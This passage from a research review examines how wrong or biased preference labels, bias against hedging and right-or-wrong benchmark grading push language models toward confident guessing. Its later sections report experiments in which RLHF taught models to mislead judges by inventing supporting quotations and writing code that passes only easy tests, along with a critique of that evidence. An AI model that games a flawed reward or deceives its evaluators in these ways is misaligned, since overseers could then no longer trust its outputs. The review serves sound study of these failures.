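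The reward margin, the average reward of the winning answer minus that of the losing one, fell steadily as more labels were swapped. According to curves fitted to the results, DeBERTa's margin had halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped, and Gemma's when 32.6% were. Accuracy in picking the winner changed much less. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%, before dropping to chance at 50%.

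This roughly matches the flip formula, which implies that swapping labels shrinks the gap between two answers long before it changes their order. But a reward model that perfectly reproduced the observed preferences would lose half its margin by the time 25% of labels were swapped, if not sooner, and Gemma had not lost that much by then. Wu suggests that larger models withstand corrupted labels better, but two models are too few to establish that.

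Training on swapped labels mostly made the models less confident. The share of test pairs that DeBERTa ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% with no labels swapped to almost zero with 50% swapped, while the share it ranked wrongly with high confidence did not grow.

The reward models also relied more on length. The Pearson correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 without swaps to 0.22 at 10% and 0.29 at 30%, then fell to 0.15 at 50% because the rewards had bunched together near zero. The paper's main text gives 0.39 for 50% swaps, but that is a Spearman (rank) correlation. It shows that a model trained on random labels still ranked answers partly by length. The model could not have learned this from the labels, so the likely source is the starting model or the training process.

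Swaps did more damage when Wu concentrated them on pairs with small margins. With 30% of labels swapped at random, DeBERTa's preference differed from the uncorrupted model's on about 20% of test pairs. The figure was 23% when Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, and 40% for the 30% with the smallest. The overall error rate was the same in all three cases, so it can't predict the damage on its own. Real raters probably also make more mistakes when two answers are close. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) simulates this by flipping more labels where a reward model scores the two answers similarly.

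In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used labels that also record how strongly a rater preferred an answer. The labels in their training data, HelpSteer2, have seven levels, from −3 for "significantly worse" to +3 for "significantly better". They replaced a share of the labels with random levels and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on the altered data. A random level favours each answer equally often, so replacing half the labels is like flipping about a quarter of them. The table shows average accuracy on two sets of test pairs.

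| Labels replaced at random | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The reward model still picked the better answer far more often than chance overall when 75% of its labels were replaced with arbitrary ones. Its accuracy fell more on RewardBench's difficult chat questions, from 72.8% to 54.8%, than on the benchmark's safety questions, from 89.7% to 74.3%.

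In a second test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels one level up or down and found almost no effect, even when they moved every label. They call this "systematic shift noise" and conclude that their method absorbs systematic biases. But they chose the direction of each move at random, so the moves largely cancelled out. A one-level move also can't reverse a preference; at most, it produces a tie. The test covers raters who misjudge how much better an answer is, but has little bearing on raters who all prefer the same wrong answer.

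Neither paper measured factual accuracy separately. Wu's test labels came from the same kind of raters as the training labels, so a reward model that had learned a bias those raters shared would have scored well.

### How many labels are wrong in real datasets

Published estimates of label noise vary widely, largely because researchers use different substitutes for the true labels. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a statistical model predicts a different one with high confidence. It flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the labels in five public datasets. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Song, Watson and colleagues at Google used the company's Gemini 3.1 Pro model to identify faulty labels in HH-RLHF. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used a separately trained reward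 model to check several datasets, including UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. It also cites how often people agreed with those labels.

| Dataset | Labels in doubt | Substitute for the truth |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 39% | Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) |
| HH-RLHF | 15% | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Song and colleagues) |
| HH-RLHF | 44% | 50 crowdworkers (Wu) |
| UltraFeedback | 6% | Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) |
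| UltraFeedback | 25% | A reward model (*When Data is the Algorithm*) |
| UltraFeedback | 32–41% | Human raters (*When Data is the Algorithm*) |

Cleanlab's figures mainly measure how predictable the labels are. If all the raters trusted confident answers, their labels would follow a regular pattern and Cleanlab would flag few of them. UltraFeedback may look so clean by this measure because a single model produced its labels. Pan and colleagues seem to have assessed each answer in HH-RLHF on its own, since they count 321,600 samples, exactly twice the number of training pairs. A mediocre answer that rightly beat a worse one could then look mislabelled, which may explain the high figure for that dataset.

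Agreement between people is also hard to interpret. Wu cites a 63% agreement rate between Anthropic's researchers and the people who labelled HH-RLHF. If the researchers were always right, 37% of the labels would be wrong. If both groups made mistakes independently and at the same rate e, then (1 − e)² + e² = 0.63, and e would be about 24.5%. Wu puts the error rate at 10% to 15%. Some disagreements may also reflect different tastes rather than mistakes.

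Gemini judges some things better, but it can make systematic errors of its own. It rated 15% of a random sample as faulty. Song and colleagues also looked for suspicious labels by showing a model similar examples and measuring how much these changed the probability of the recorded label. Gemini rated 32% of the records they flagged this way as faulty.

Training tended to override the faulty labels. When Song and colleagues trained a model on HH-RLHF with DPO, its ranking matched the label in 71% of clean pairs but in only 41% of pairs with a confirmed fault. The other labels seem to have outweighed the faulty ones, as one would expect if the mistakes were scattered. Retraining after repairing or removing the flagged training records raised overall accuracy by only 0.5% to 0.6%.

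Some of the mistakes that Song and colleagues found in HelpSteer2 look less random. Its raters also scored individual answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Song and colleagues audited 8,433 answers with the top score and matched suspicious ones with similar answers that had scored below 2, which gave 70 pairs. Gemini found the same flaw in both answers in 18 of these pairs, compared with four of 70 pairs in a control group. The flaws included invented citations, wrong dates and ignored formatting instructions. Song and colleagues suggest that raters favour fluent, well-formatted hallucinations. If so, this is a shared bias, much like the crowdworkers' tendency to overlook errors in assertive answers. But 18 cases with several kinds of flaw are weak evidence for it.

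Wrong labels can come from software bugs as well as from raters. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went unnoticed for months. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

### Do unreliable raters lean one way?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Position* that removing unreliable raters changed the average judgment of harm. If those raters had made mistakes in every direction, removing them would have made the average more precise without moving it. The researchers analysed PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. To find inconsistent raters, they looked for people who gave very different scores to prompts with similar meanings. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request in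 more technical language.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Their inconsistency therefore resembled a bias towards leniency more than random noise.

The scale may explain part of this link, since a rater who scores almost everything near 100 will have a high average and little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

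The study is about harm, where people can reasonably differ, so its results may not apply to factual questions. Consistency is also a poor guide to factual accuracy, since a rater with a false belief can give the same wrong label every time.

Working conditions might also bias many raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that prolonged stress and exposure to distressing material could lead raters to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They have proposed a test of this hypothesis but have no results yet. Their audit would give a chatbot 200 prompts, 50 in each of four categories: trauma, loneliness, neutral requests for information and borderline safety cases. Software would then measure, for example, how early each answer validates the user's feelings and how soon it turns to practical advice. If the hypothesis is right, the comforting style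 should be strongest on the distressing prompts and close to normal on the neutral ones.

A planned pilot study would compare three training stages of one open model, Tülu 3 8B. Because the stages differ in training data and method, even a clear result couldn't show that raters' stress was responsible. A more direct test would track whether individual raters' choices change as their exposure builds up, but companies keep those records private. The hypothesis is about emotional tone, though tiredness could plausibly affect fact-checking in a similar way. Raters who stop looking things up have to judge by how an answer reads, so they would tend to miss the same errors.

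### Errors on obscure facts

Raters can mislabel claims about obscure facts because they don't know, for instance, which university a poet attended. These mistakes don't fit neatly under random error or shared bias. They depend on the subject, so they aren't random, but they don't have to involve a preference for any style.

Suppose 90% of the pairs in a dataset are about familiar facts, and raters choose the true answer in 90% of them. The other 10% are about obscure facts, where the false answer usually sounds more plausible, so raters choose the true one only 40% of the time. Overall, 15% of the labels are wrong, which would do little harm if the mistakes were spread evenly. But most of the labels on obscure facts favor the false answer, and collecting more labels from the same raters would not change that.

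Correcting for the average error rate would make this worse. With e at 15%, the flip formula gives p = (0.40 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.30), or about 36%. The correction assumes that slips have pulled the preference towards 50%, so it moves the estimate away from 50%, which here is also further from the truth.

Looking for labels that contradict those on similar texts doesn't help much either. Pan and colleagues train a reward model that ignores such labels, but if most raters are wrong about a minor poet, the few correct labels will be the ones it ignores. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when errors resemble a regular pattern.

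Raters who have no idea might instead split evenly between the true answer and the false one. Their labels then contain no information about which is true, so other features, such as length or tone, are likely to determine the reward. An invented date would receive about the same reward as the real one.

A reward model could still do better than its raters on these questions. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model, which may encode some facts that the raters don't know. If the reward model learns from familiar subjects that raters prefer true answers, it might apply the same rule to obscure ones. But it can also detect obscure subjects from rare names and technical terms, and learn that raters often reject the true answer on those subjects. The corruption experiments can't show which happens, because none of them corrupted labels only where raters lacked knowledge.

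*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, proposes accounting for raters' ignorance during training. It adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula according to how well a rater's choice is likely to match what that person really values. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods did. But a developer first has to estimate what raters know, and would probably need gold labels on obscure subjects to do that well.

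## Preference for confident answers, as distinct from mistakes about facts

A rater can prefer a false answer without being wrong about any fact. ChatGPT invented a machine-learning title for Adam Kalai's dissertation but correctly said that the work came from Carnegie Mellon University. The real title, which Kalai and colleagues list in their references, is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". A rater who looked this up would know that ChatGPT's title was wrong, but might still choose that answer over "I don't know" because it gets the university and the general subject right. Another rater might choose it because "I don't know" seems unhelpful.

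The chatbot learns to guess when trained on these labels, just as it would if the rater had believed the title. But more time and better sources would help only a rater who believed the title, because the other rater already knew it was wrong.

### When a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a chatbot gets a certain kind of question right with probability p, and raters compare its guess with "I don't know". A right guess beats the abstention with probability a. A wrong guess that the rater recognises as wrong beats it with probability d. Raters fail to recognise a share m of the wrong guesses (the miss rate) and treat them as right, so these also win with probability a. Overall, the guess wins with probability

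pa + (1 − p)(ma + (1 − m)d)

If this is above one half, most labels favour guessing, and training on them pushes the chatbot towards it.

Let a be 0.95 and d be 0.1, so that raters nearly always reward a right answer and seldom reward one they know to be wrong. If they miss no errors, the guess wins with probability 0.1 + 0.85p, which exceeds one half when p is above about 0.47. Even these raters would teach the chatbot to guess when the guess is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The table shows the effect of changing m or d.

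| Miss rate (m) | Chance that a recognised wrong guess wins (d) | Chance that any wrong guess wins | Guessing pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0 (always) |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 (always) |

When d is 0.1, guessing is always the better choice if the miss rate m is above about 47%. Two of the studies of rater accuracy found miss rates of roughly 80%, though they looked at longer answers. Guessing is also always the better choice when m is 0 and d is 0.6, even though these raters make no factual mistakes. If the chatbot is right 30% of the time, its guesses win about 71% of comparisons when m is 0.6 and d is 0.1, and 70.5% when m is 0 and d is 0.6, so someone who had only the labels could hardly tell the two groups of raters apart.

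The calculation assumes that the reward model can't distinguish right guesses from wrong ones. If it could, and raters caught every error, the Bradley-Terry formula would put a right guess about 2.9 above the abstention and a wrong one about 2.2 below it. Guessing would then earn more reward on average than abstaining when p was above 0.43, so the result doesn't change much.

### Hedged answers in preference data

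The values of a and d above are illustrative. The closest published tests mostly compare a plain answer with a hedged one, such as "I think it's Paris", and a hedged answer still makes a stronger claim than "I don't know".

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched several preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, for phrases that weaken or strengthen a claim. Weakening phrases appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Strengthening phrases, such as "I'm certain", were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95% versus 2.72%). The raters therefore had a mild bias against hedges but did not favor emphatic certainty.

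An open-source reward model from the OpenAssistant project, trained on these datasets, showed a much stronger preference. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and weakened ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and weakened statements implies a 99.7% chance that a rater would choose the plain one. The slight tilt in the data can't explain a gap that large on its own. The short test replies may have been unlike most of the reward model's training texts.

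Readers take plain statements as confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers to hard questions about capitals and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. Participants said they would rely on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that expressed certainty, and would look up about 90% of the hedged ones.

Raters who reject hedged answers may still be making a sensible judgment about the facts. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports tests in which models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so a rater with no time to check would do better to pick the unhedged answer. This shortcut would still miss most errors, since about three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. A similar shortcut could explain the 2023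 finding that crowdworkers gave higher scores to assertive-sounding answers.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two copies of the same RewardBench answer, one with a random high confidence score (7 to 10) and one with a random low score (0 to 3). The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even for answers that the dataset marked as worse. Because the copies were otherwise identical, mistakes about facts can't explain this preference.

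Leng and colleagues also asked chatbots to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. Versions not yet trained on preference pairs gave widely varying ratings, while those trained with RLHF or DPO mostly gave high ones. Zhou and colleagues had found a similar change in the wording of GPT-3 and Llama 2 models. Before RLHF, the models used more phrases expressing uncertainty than certainty, and afterwards they used more expressing certainty.

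As a remedy, Leng and colleagues trained a reward model further to prefer high confidence on the answers marked as better and low confidence on the others. This reduced the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy by 6.44 percentage points for one Llama model on grade-school maths problems, and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. The method needs no gold labels, but it relies on the existing preference labels to decide which answers should be given with high confidence. If raters missed an error and marked a false answer as better, the method would teach the reward model to prefer that answer stated confidently.

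### Newer reward models

The bias also appears in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models alongside the OpenAssistant model. The researchers began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and others with "The answer is". A good reward model should rank the plain right answer first, followed by the hedged right answer, the hedged wrong answer and the plain wrong answer.

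The table's two middle columns are for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The last column shows the average drop, over four tests, in how often the reward model picked the right answer over an unhedged wrong one when the right answer was hedged.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong beats plain wrong | Hedged right beats plain wrong | Accuracy lost to the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (older) | 37.6% | 46.0% | 9.4 points |
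| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% | 30.9% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% | 55.6% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% | 56.8% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% | 46.3% | 27.1 points |

When both answers were wrong, the reward models nearly always preferred the one that expressed no doubt. The only exception in the four tests was AllenAI's model, which chose the hedged answer 62.6% of the time on a set of questions with plausible wrong answers. Skywork-Llama-8B led a major reward-model leaderboard when Fein and colleagues tested it, but on MMLU it preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged right one more than half the time. The older model lost the least accuracy, probably because it was already poor at picking right answers.

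Fein and colleagues then located a direction in each reward model's internal activations that separated hedged answers from plain ones, and removed it. The recent models' accuracy loss shrank to less than two points, and average accuracy on the leaderboard's own test stayed at 70.1%. The bias against hedging therefore seems largely separate from how these models recognise correct answers. The study didn't trace the source of the bias, which may be human raters, AI-written labels or the language models the reward models were built on.

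Instructions can change d, the chance that a rater prefers a guess they know is wrong. A scoring prompt in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives 1 out of 5 to a confident, entirely wrong answer, 2 to an unconfident, entirely wrong answer, and 3 to "I don't know". A judge who followed it would never prefer a guess they knew to be entirely wrong over "I don't know". But a confident answer with minor errors also gets 3, so it could tie with "I don't know".

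*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a dataset in which fixed rules decide the preference. If the supplied text doesn't contain the answer, an abstention beats any attempt. If the text does contain the answer, even a wrong attempt beats an abstention, because the rules check for an attempt before they check whether it is correct. In effect, d is 0 for the unanswerable questions and 1 for the answerable ones. A model trained on these labels might learn to abstain when the text doesn't contain the answer and to guess when it has trouble understanding the text.

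### Tests that give no credit for abstaining

Automatic grading can reward guessing even without a human rater. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever p is above 0. In the earlier formula, a is 1, m is 0 and d is 0.5, because a wrong answer ties with an abstention.

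Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist through the later stages of training because most benchmarks reward guessing. They imagine two models that are identical except that one answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain and the other always guesses. The one that guesses scores higher on most leaderboards, so developers who compete for high scores have a reason to build it. Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and under its grading instructions "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

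Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold that the test's instructions state openly. The expected score of a guess becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake) and 9 points at 0.9. Under ordinary grading, a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365. With a threshold of 0.5, it has an expected score of about −0.99, so the model should say that it doesn't know.

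Some schemes already use a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. *TIAR* (2026) analyses a training method that gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, and Artificial Analysis's net score for factual questions seems to work the same way.

The rule also lets us roughly compare raters with exams. Raters with an a of 0.95 and a d of 0.1 who catch every wrong answer favor guessing when p is above 0.47, as does an exam that deducts 0.89 points for a wrong answer. If the raters miss 20% of wrong answers, the equivalent penalty falls to 0.51 points, and if they miss 47%, it falls to zero.

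Many hallucination tests already penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues propose adding the penalty to the benchmarks that developers compete on, such as SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix faults in software. They also want the instructions to state the threshold, because the best level of caution depends on it. If the penalty were unstated, the test would arbitrarily favour either a cautious model or a bold one, even though each could be best for some purpose.

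### Objections to the grading argument

A benchmark score doesn't by itself change a model's parameters. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) links the harm to cases where benchmark problems are also used for training, as with GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. There, a response without the right number scores zero, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. The paper also notes that the incentive is stronger in multiple-choice tests, where a blind guess has a fair chance of being right. On an open question, a blind guess gains almost nothing. Developers may also use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, but outsiders can't easily measure how much this encourages guessing.

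Raters who dislike "I don't know" could produce overconfidence after RLHF even if no benchmark existed, so fixing the benchmarks might leave it in place. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) may therefore attribute too much to benchmarks when it lists this overconfidence among the effects of right-or-wrong grading.

Models may also fail to act on a stated penalty. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 frontier models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could abstain. At a penalty of 100, answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 99%. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of answers wrong.

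Those models are now old, and more recent evidence is mixed. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that a 2026 follow-up by Kalai's group found that four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored worse than a model that never answered would have.

Moon's own experiments used 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. Yet with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points. The models were responding to the wording, and the threshold had almost no effect, though someone who saw only the 91% could easily think they were following it.

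The models' estimates of whether they were right were somewhat useful. Moon had each model estimate whether its answer was correct, adjusted the estimates using questions with known answers, and kept only the answers with estimates above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this kept 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. With the added line, the models themselves had answered only 7% of the questions. But the adjustment didn't always work on new questions. When Moon fitted it to one set of trivia questions and applied it to another set about more obscure facts, the results at a threshold of 0.75 were worse than never answering.

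The failure of stated penalties is not conclusive, because Kalai and colleagues expect developers to train models for the new tests. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. They gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, 11.4% of the model's answers were wrong. With a penalty of 1 point, 6.25% were wrong, and the model still solved 87.6% of the problems, about one percentage point fewer than without the penalty. Training with the penalty had therefore taught the model to withhold or correct nearly half of its wrong answers. No raters took part, so the scoring alone explains why those errors had persisted.

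Heavier penalties made the model abstain more often. At 10 points, wrong answers fell to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, a smaller model with a penalty of 20 stopped answering altogether.

The right penalty is also hard to predict because models improve during training. *Honesty Is a Race* describes a small model that initially got 70% of its answers to GSM8K problems right.

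With a penalty of about 3 points for a wrong answer, answering improves a model's expected score only if the model is right more than 75% of the time. The model passed that level within 40 training steps, so it kept answering 94% of the problems. In the *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) runs with a penalty of about 9 points, the model needed to be right 90% of the time but reached only 77% to 80%. It soon stopped answering during training, even though it would have got most of the problems right.

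Training can also make models abstain too often. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that when training did not penalize a model for declining questions it could have answered, the model's false refusals rose substantially and its accuracy on those questions dropped sharply. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports better results with moderate rewards for "I don't know", which reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

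Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves a lot out. A biography may contain thirty true statements and one false one, and a wrong middle name does less harm than a wrong drug dose. A model can also express doubt by leaving out a detail or asking what the user meant. "Sometime in autumn" would be a true and fairly useful answer to a question about Kalai's birthday, but a test that accepted only the exact date would give it no credit.

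## From wrong labels to false answers: what training experiments show

A reward model may learn raters' mistakes, but the third premise also requires that training on those mistakes makes the chatbot state more falsehoods. The ideal test would compare two copies of the same model, one trained on ordinary labels and one on gold labels. Some published experiments come close, but most of them changed something besides the labels.

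### InstructGPT before and after feedback

The best-known early results come from InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how about 40 contractors wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of many other prompts, and these rankings were the preference data for RLHF.

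The contractors also checked the finished models for hallucination on "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarising a supplied text, where the answer should only use information from the text. GPT-3 made up information in 41% of its answers and InstructGPT in 21%.

InstructGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3 but more than an intermediate model, which had been trained to imitate contractors' example answers but had not yet gone through RLHF. People sometimes cite InstructGPT as evidence that RLHF makes hallucination worse, but only the comparison with the intermediate model supports that. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), gives figures for all three models.

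| Model | Answers with made-up information | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 22.4% |
| After imitating example answers | 7.8% | 20.6% |
| InstructGPT (after RLHF as well) | 17.2% | 41.3% |

OpenAI gives 17.2% for InstructGPT, while the paper gives 21%, perhaps because the paper pools models of different sizes. By either figure, imitation removed most of the made-up information and RLHF brought some of it back.

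That rise may not have come from raters' factual mistakes. OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished models. A contractor who noticed an invented detail in an otherwise better summary could therefore have preferred that summary and still followed the instructions, just as a rater might knowingly prefer a wrong guess to "I don't know". Contractors who missed the detail had the source text in front of them, so they missed it through carelessness or haste rather than lack of knowledge.

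On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the same RLHF stage doubled the score. Ouyang and colleagues found one exception, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that scored slightly lower than GPT-3 of the same size. So the same preference labels may have taught the models to embellish summaries and to repeat fewer myths.

Other models have done worse on TruthfulQA after similar training. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) had models pick the right answer to each of the 817 questions from a list, and accuracy fell by 25% on average. Most of the loss came from the supervised stage, in which models imitate example answers, and less came from training on preferences. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because picking an answer from a list is a different task from composing one. Neither study compared ordinary labels with better ones.

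Another weakness of the InstructGPT figures is that people counted the hallucinations. If RLHF teaches a model to make its errors harder to notice, the measured rate will be lower than the true one.

### Training against judges who make mistakes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested that possibility by comparing raters' verdicts with known correct answers, before and after RLHF, on one reading task and one programming task.

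In the reading task, the model chooses between two answers to a question about a long passage and argues for its choice. The questions come from the QuALITY dataset, in which three to five people with no time limit had settled the right answers. In the programming task, the model writes a Python program to solve a problem from the APPS dataset. The program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for that problem, and problems have 34 tests on average.

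Wen and colleagues trained models with three reward signals:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from people's judgments of similar answers and arguments. These came from an earlier study that set its judges no time limit.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots.
- For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests.

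The programming rule stood in for human checking because there were too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts correlated with the raters' at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

The programming experiment is a controlled version of a shared bias. A program that passes the easy tests but fails the hard ones always earns the reward, just as a fully correct program does.

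Both models had about 7 billion parameters. To evaluate them, Wen and colleagues hired 35 people with reading experience, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

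The table shows the changes in raters' approval rate, error rate, and miss rate. The paper calls the miss rate the false positive rate and calculates it on questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Training reward | Approval | Wrong verdicts | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
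| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three, so the models had mostly become better at winning approval. After the models were trained with the task-specific reward, the readers were wrong more than half the time.

The raters put at least as much effort into judging the outputs written after RLHF. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

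Three minutes is very little time for the reading task, though. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 3,700 words. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read that much, so the raters could only search for the relevant part or trust the model's quotations.

Those quotations were often unreliable. The models invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but raters found the evidence invented after RLHF more convincing. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with supposed passages full of economic statistics, and a rater agreed with the answer, citing the statistics. Before RLHF, the models had also tended to contradict themselves, for instance by defending answer A and then choosing B, which revealed the error.

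The programs changed in a similar way. Those written after RLHF had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so raters struggled to follow them and relied on a few tests. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the rater's first test.

These results only partly support the third premise. Training on a flawed reward made wrong answers harder to detect but hardly changed how many there were. Wen and colleagues counted only wrong choices between two options, which may just be misreadings. They did not count falsehoods in the model's arguments, such as invented quotations, which are hallucinations. After RLHF, the model might have invented more quotations, or only more convincing ones.

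### The run with correct rewards

The most important comparison for the third premise is in an appendix to the paper. Wen and colleagues repeated the training with correct rewards, so that a reading answer earned the reward only if the choice was right, and a program only if it passed all the tests. They then had people judge the models' answers to 160 of the original 250 questions.

This time correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The raters' miss rate grew much less than it had with the flawed rewards. In programming, the raters' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. The models and the training method were the same as before, so the flaws in the reward seem to have caused much of the damage.

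In the reading task, however, the correct reward differed from the flawed one in more than accuracy, because it depended only on the model's choice and not on its argument. Nothing in training therefore made the arguments more persuasive, and the raters often found them unconvincing and said they were unsure. A judge who knew the right answer but also favored well-made arguments might have produced a model between the two. The programming comparison is cleaner because both rewards came from tests, and one used more of them.

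### The cut-off stories

The reading experiment had a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. They had planned to build on the experiment and reran it with the general reward model. As in the original, the reward rose during training while accuracy slipped. But their trained models also gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

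The code had cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. To see how much this mattered, the researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one was still enough to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that about 86% of the validation questions and 89% of the training questions had become unanswerable. It could be wrong about some of these, but it chose the right answer from the full text more than 90% of the time.

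These percentages put a rough limit on what the model could have learned. If it answered every answerable question correctly and guessed on the rest, it would score

0.14 + 0.86 × 0.5 = 0.57

or 57%. It started at about 52%, so even perfect training on correct labels could have gained only about five points, unless the wording of the options gave some answers away. The finding that correctness barely moved therefore says little about raters. It also makes the gain in correctness with correct rewards harder to interpret, if that run used the same shortened passages.

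The reward models had even less information, because they received the question, the two options and the argument but never saw the passage. Chandna and colleagues argue that such a reward model can judge only whether an argument sounds right, so a chatbot that can't find the answer will learn to invent support for a guess.

They then fixed the general-reward experiment by giving both the chatbot and the reward model the full story, which required Llama 3.1, a newer model that can take in longer texts. They also had the chatbot reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, along with the reward.

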